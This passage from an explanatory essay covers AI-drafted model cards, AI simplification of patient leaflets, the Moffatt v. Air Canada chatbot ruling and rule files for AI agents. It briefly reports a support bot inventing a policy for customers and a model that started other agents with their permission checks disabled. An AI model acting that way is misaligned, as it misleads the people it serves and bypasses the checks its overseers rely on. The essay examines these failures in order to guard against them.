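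*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 2,541 sets of documents, each linking a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. AI agents wrote the reference cards. One agent found relevant passages, three small models drafted each field with a supporting quotation, and an editor model checked the drafts against the sources and merged them. Ten language models, two of which had helped make the reference cards, then had to write the same cards from the papers alone.

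Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct did best, with its model cards averaging 4.55 out of 5 from a panel of AI judges, but it left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 and filled in only 22% of the fields, so a card can score well on quality while omitting most of them. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of the fields for plain facts, such as a model's details, and less than 50% for ethical considerations.

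Agreement between drafts was a poor sign of truth. The three drafting models agreed closely about ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained nothing on the subject and each model produced similar filler. The result for Qwen should also be discounted somewhat, because the same model had picked the source passages for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges.

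A related team went further with empty fields. The system in Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), *AdaQE-CG*, first searches a model's own paper repeatedly, refining its questions each time. If a field is still empty, it writes an entry based on the cards of similar models. The researchers asked both AI judges and two groups of graduate students to mark the results out of 5:

| Who marked the model cards | Generated cards | Cards by people |
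|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| First group of students | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Second group of students | 3.32 | 3.50 |

Both AI judges slightly preferred the AI-generated cards, but both groups of students rated the human-written cards highest on all five qualities they scored. A developer that checked its AI-written cards only with AI judges would conclude that it no longer needed human writers.

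Filling gaps from other models' cards is the riskiest step in any of these systems. In a sample card for a coding model, the system took the licence, "MIT", from other models' cards. It flags the entry as borrowed, and the licence may well be correct. But a licence is a legal permission for one product, and a company that relied on the wrong one could ship software it had no right to use. The paper also treats limitations as shared by similar models. A borrowed limitation is a reasonable suggestion for what to test, but printed in a card it may not apply to the model, just as a warning copied from another maker's drill may not apply to the drill being sold.

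### Cheap drafts and expensive checking

The case for automation starts with the many models that have no card. A Hugging Face employee once needed about 40 minutes to write a full card. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about 370 years to document a million models. Reading a paper of ordinary length with the best model in the MetaGAI test would cost less than a US cent at the prices Zhang and colleagues used. If a model's developer will never write a card, a draft that is clearly labelled as a draft is better than no card.

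AI-written cards are hardest to check when a website generates them for other people's models, because the developers may never have approved the text and the website has no expert who knows the model. The website would have to answer for errors it has little means of finding. A developer that drafts its own card with AI is better placed to find errors, because it knows the model, and to answer for them, because its name is on the document.

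Reorganising an existing card is safer than writing a new one. Toma and colleagues had a language model move the text of the same 48 cards into a standard template. The model lost a median of only 4.5% of the facts. About 10% of the sections needed corrections because the model had added something, often in the section on intended users, where it made up readers the developer had never named. A defined reader is the first of the six requirements, so a reviewer should check that section before any other.

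Model cards may get worse as AI writes more of them. An analysis of two million models on Hugging Face found that documentation quality declined as developers used more templates and automatic text, according to the *AdaQE-CG* paper by Zhang and colleagues. The decline may be worst while AI drafts are passable, because nobody relies on an obviously bad draft and a reliably good one does no harm. If about half the cards contain a mistake, usually in one section of 34, a reviewer has to check all 34 against the sources to find it, and will probably read faster after ten clean cards.

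System cards for the most capable models carry a further risk, because their developers have a commercial interest in reassuring conclusions and a fluent draft makes a weak argument harder to notice. Anthropic's cards already include Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, which is useful evidence but not an independent check. A company could instead measure how many errors its human reviewers catch. If it planted ten false statements in a draft and a reviewer found seven, it would know that roughly three in ten errors were getting through.

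### Rewriting safety text in plainer words

AI can also rewrite text that a competent person has already written. This may be its most valuable use in documentation, because so much safety text is too hard for its readers. *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models* reports that 36% of US adults have basic or below-basic health literacy. A printed leaflet has to suit every reader, but a language model could write one version for a nurse and another for an anxious sixteen-year-old.

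Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, finds that language models consistently make texts easier to read but struggle to reach the sixth-grade level (ages 11 to 12) that the American Medical Association recommends. *Language models in digital psychiatry* (Aich, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and judged them unsuitable for deployment because reading levels varied widely and some text was off topic. The newest OpenAI model in that test was GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better.

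Readability formulas can miss improvements. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in clinic letters, describes a study in which ChatGPT's simplified versions of doctors' letters lowered the reading age only from 17 to 16. But 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.4 out of 5 with the new letters and 2.6 with the originals, and all 15 preferred the new ones. ISO's plain language standard rejects such formulas for this reason.

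These patients, however, rated how well they felt they understood, which is a weaker measure than the right and wrong answers that the FDA counts for medicine labels. A rewrite that leaves out a difficult condition will feel easier to understand. Much of the field has the same limit. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* pools 38 studies with 387 lay readers, and its main outcomes are ratings and readability scores.

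Experts can notice missing information. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts rated simplified versions of letters describing patients' hospital treatment. The model rewrote each letter either as a whole or one section at a time.

| Ratings in which the expert agreed that the text was | Whole letter at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
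| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible to patients | 88% | 97% |

Working through the letter in sections seems to have reduced omissions, though the difference could be due to chance. Altogether, the expert did not agree that the text was harmless in 17 of the 120 ratings, which is far too many for a hospital to send the letters out unchecked.

An invented example shows how a shorter sentence can become dangerous. Suppose a packet of painkillers carries this text:

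> Take one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, up to a maximum of eight tablets in 24 hours. Do not take with any other paracetamol-containing products, including cold and flu remedies.

A language model asked for something simpler might produce this:

> Take one or two tablets when you need them. Do not take more than eight a day.

Each sentence is easy, and the limit of eight tablets is still there. But the limit is safe only for someone who takes no other paracetamol. A person with flu could take all eight tablets (4,000 mg) and four sachets of a cold remedy with 1,000 mg in each, and so take twice the maximum dose while obeying the rewritten text. The rewrite also lost the four-hour gap. A better version is longer than the bad one and still easier than the original:

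> **Do not take other medicines that contain paracetamol. Many cold and flu remedies do.** Too much paracetamol can destroy your liver and kill you. Take 1 or 2 tablets. Wait at least 4 hours before you take more. Do not take more than 8 tablets in 24 hours.

A reviewer could catch this kind of loss with the method Toma and colleagues used on model cards. They broke the original into single facts and looked for each one in the new version. For the painkiller, the list would have four items: the dose, the gap between doses, the daily limit and the ban on other paracetamol. A language model can draft the list, but a person should correct it, because a model that omits a condition when rewriting may also leave it out of the list.

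Whether anyone does this check depends on who asked for the rewrite. Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, accept a distinction between institutions that curate simplified text and patients who simplify it for themselves. A hospital that sends out a rewritten letter can have a doctor approve it and is responsible for the result, but a patient who pastes a leaflet into a chatbot has no reviewer. If the chatbot makes an error, the drug's maker wrote a correct leaflet and the chatbot's developer will probably point to its terms of use, so the patient may bear the loss unless a court decides that the bad rewrite was a product defect.

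### The chatbot as the manual

Many people now ask the product or the company's chatbot instead of looking for the manual. A Canadian tribunal has considered who is responsible when the reply is wrong. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Relying on this, Moffatt bought two flights and applied within days. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

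In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, and that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called the latter argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

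The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind higher courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case offers little guidance on modern language models. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. But the reasoning is easy to apply to language models. It weakens disclaimers that tell people to check a chatbot's answers, because a company that offers a chatbot as its source of information can't expect customers to treat it as unreliable.

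In April 2025 a support bot for Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, invented a policy, whereas Air Canada's chatbot had contradicted an existing one. Users had been logged out when they switched computers, and the bot, which signed its emails "Sam", told one of them that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Customers complained online and some cancelled before Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and said the company would label AI replies to support emails. Checking the reply against the manual would not have revealed the error, because the manual did not cover the subject.

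Chatbots are also unreliable sources of information about themselves. They have some self-knowledge. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, without any text that described the code as insecure, and the model then described its code as insecure. But most questions that users ask about a chatbot concern the product around the model, such as what the paid plan includes or whether the app keeps deleted conversations. Developers finish most of a model's training before they settle such details, so the model can answer correctly only if its instructions or the pages it can search contain the current facts. If several models share the name GPT-6, the chatbot may guess when a user asks which one is replying.

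A company can reduce these errors by having its chatbot answer only from help pages that a competent writer maintains, show the passage it used, and pass the question to a person when no passage fits. Cursor's bot would then have had nothing to quote about devices. The company still needs to test the answers, because a chatbot produces a new text for every customer. If the chatbot answers 196 of 200 test questions from the manual correctly, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 95%. At 5,000 questions a week, that would mean 250 wrong answers, each seen by only one customer. A misprint in a paper manual is the same for everyone, so the company will hear about it and can correct it.

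### Documents that AI agents read

Some documents are now written for software to read. An AI agent that makes payments or changes a company's files needs rules for what it may do, and *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format for them. A Policy Card is a structured file that both people and programs can read. Each rule names an action, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. The card must include an owner and a version number, and can include an expiry date.

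One example covers an agent that makes bank payments in the UK. It may pay if the customer's identity and risk checks are clean, the amount is at most £2,000 and the customer has paid this person before. It must ask a person if the risk score is high, if a new payee would receive £1,000 or more, or if the customer's location looks wrong. It must refuse if, for instance, the payee is on a sanctions list. Here is what these rules mean for five payments with otherwise clean checks:

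| Payment | Which rules apply |
|---|---|
| £50 to a regular payee | Allow |
| £1,500 to a new payee | Ask a person |
| £50 to a regular payee, from an unexpected location | Allow, and also ask a person |
| £500 to a new payee | None |
| £5,000 to a regular payee | None |

The printed rules are a selection, so the full card may settle the last three cases. The cases still illustrate how the software differs from a human reader. A bank clerk who found no rule for a £5,000 payment would ask a colleague, whereas the software's response depends on a default setting elsewhere. The checks Mavračić describes for a new card test for missing fields and inconsistent dates, but not for payments that no rule covers.

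Testing could find the gaps, and an AI agent is easier to test than human readers. HRA Pharma had to interview 703 people about its contraceptive label, while a bank could run thousands of invented payments past its agent overnight and repeat the test after every edit. Mavračić recommends stress tests of this kind.

An agent may read a rule and still break it, so the card is only a warning unless separate software checks every payment against it and blocks the forbidden ones, as a guard on a grinder blocks contact with the wheel. Anthropic has reported that one of its models sometimes started other agents with their permission checks disabled, so a bank should prefer the separate software. The bank is responsible for the payment in both cases, and the card names an owner whom staff can ask about the rule.

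*Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) introduces cards that tell an agent what to conclude instead of what it may do. An automated system can draft a card, but the card isn't authoritative until a named expert signs it off, which is close to the 82079-1 requirement for a competent author. Each card also lists the conditions under which its reasoning fails. In the paper's example, a card helps a wind-farm agent decide whether gearbox vibration means a damaged bearing. If someone greased the bearing within the previous 48 hours, the vibration reading is unreliable, and the agent must ask a person before it sends out a crew.

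The same card includes a plain-language explanation for human reviewers, which limits the diagnosis to periods when the wind speed is within the turbine's normal range but omits the 48-hour condition. An engineer who read only that explanation could approve a pointless and expensive repair, even though the agent had the full list of conditions.

Audience analysis therefore has to cover two readers: the agent and the person who approves or changes the rules. The agent needs every condition, exact units and a rule for conflicts, but not a signal word or a coloured panel. It still benefits from short documents. When Zhang and colleagues gave their best model the code repository and web page as well as the paper, its MetaGAI cards hardly improved, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding facts scattered through long texts. An employee asked to raise the £2,000 limit needs to know what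 the limit protects against, so the card should include that reason even though the agent can follow the rule without it.
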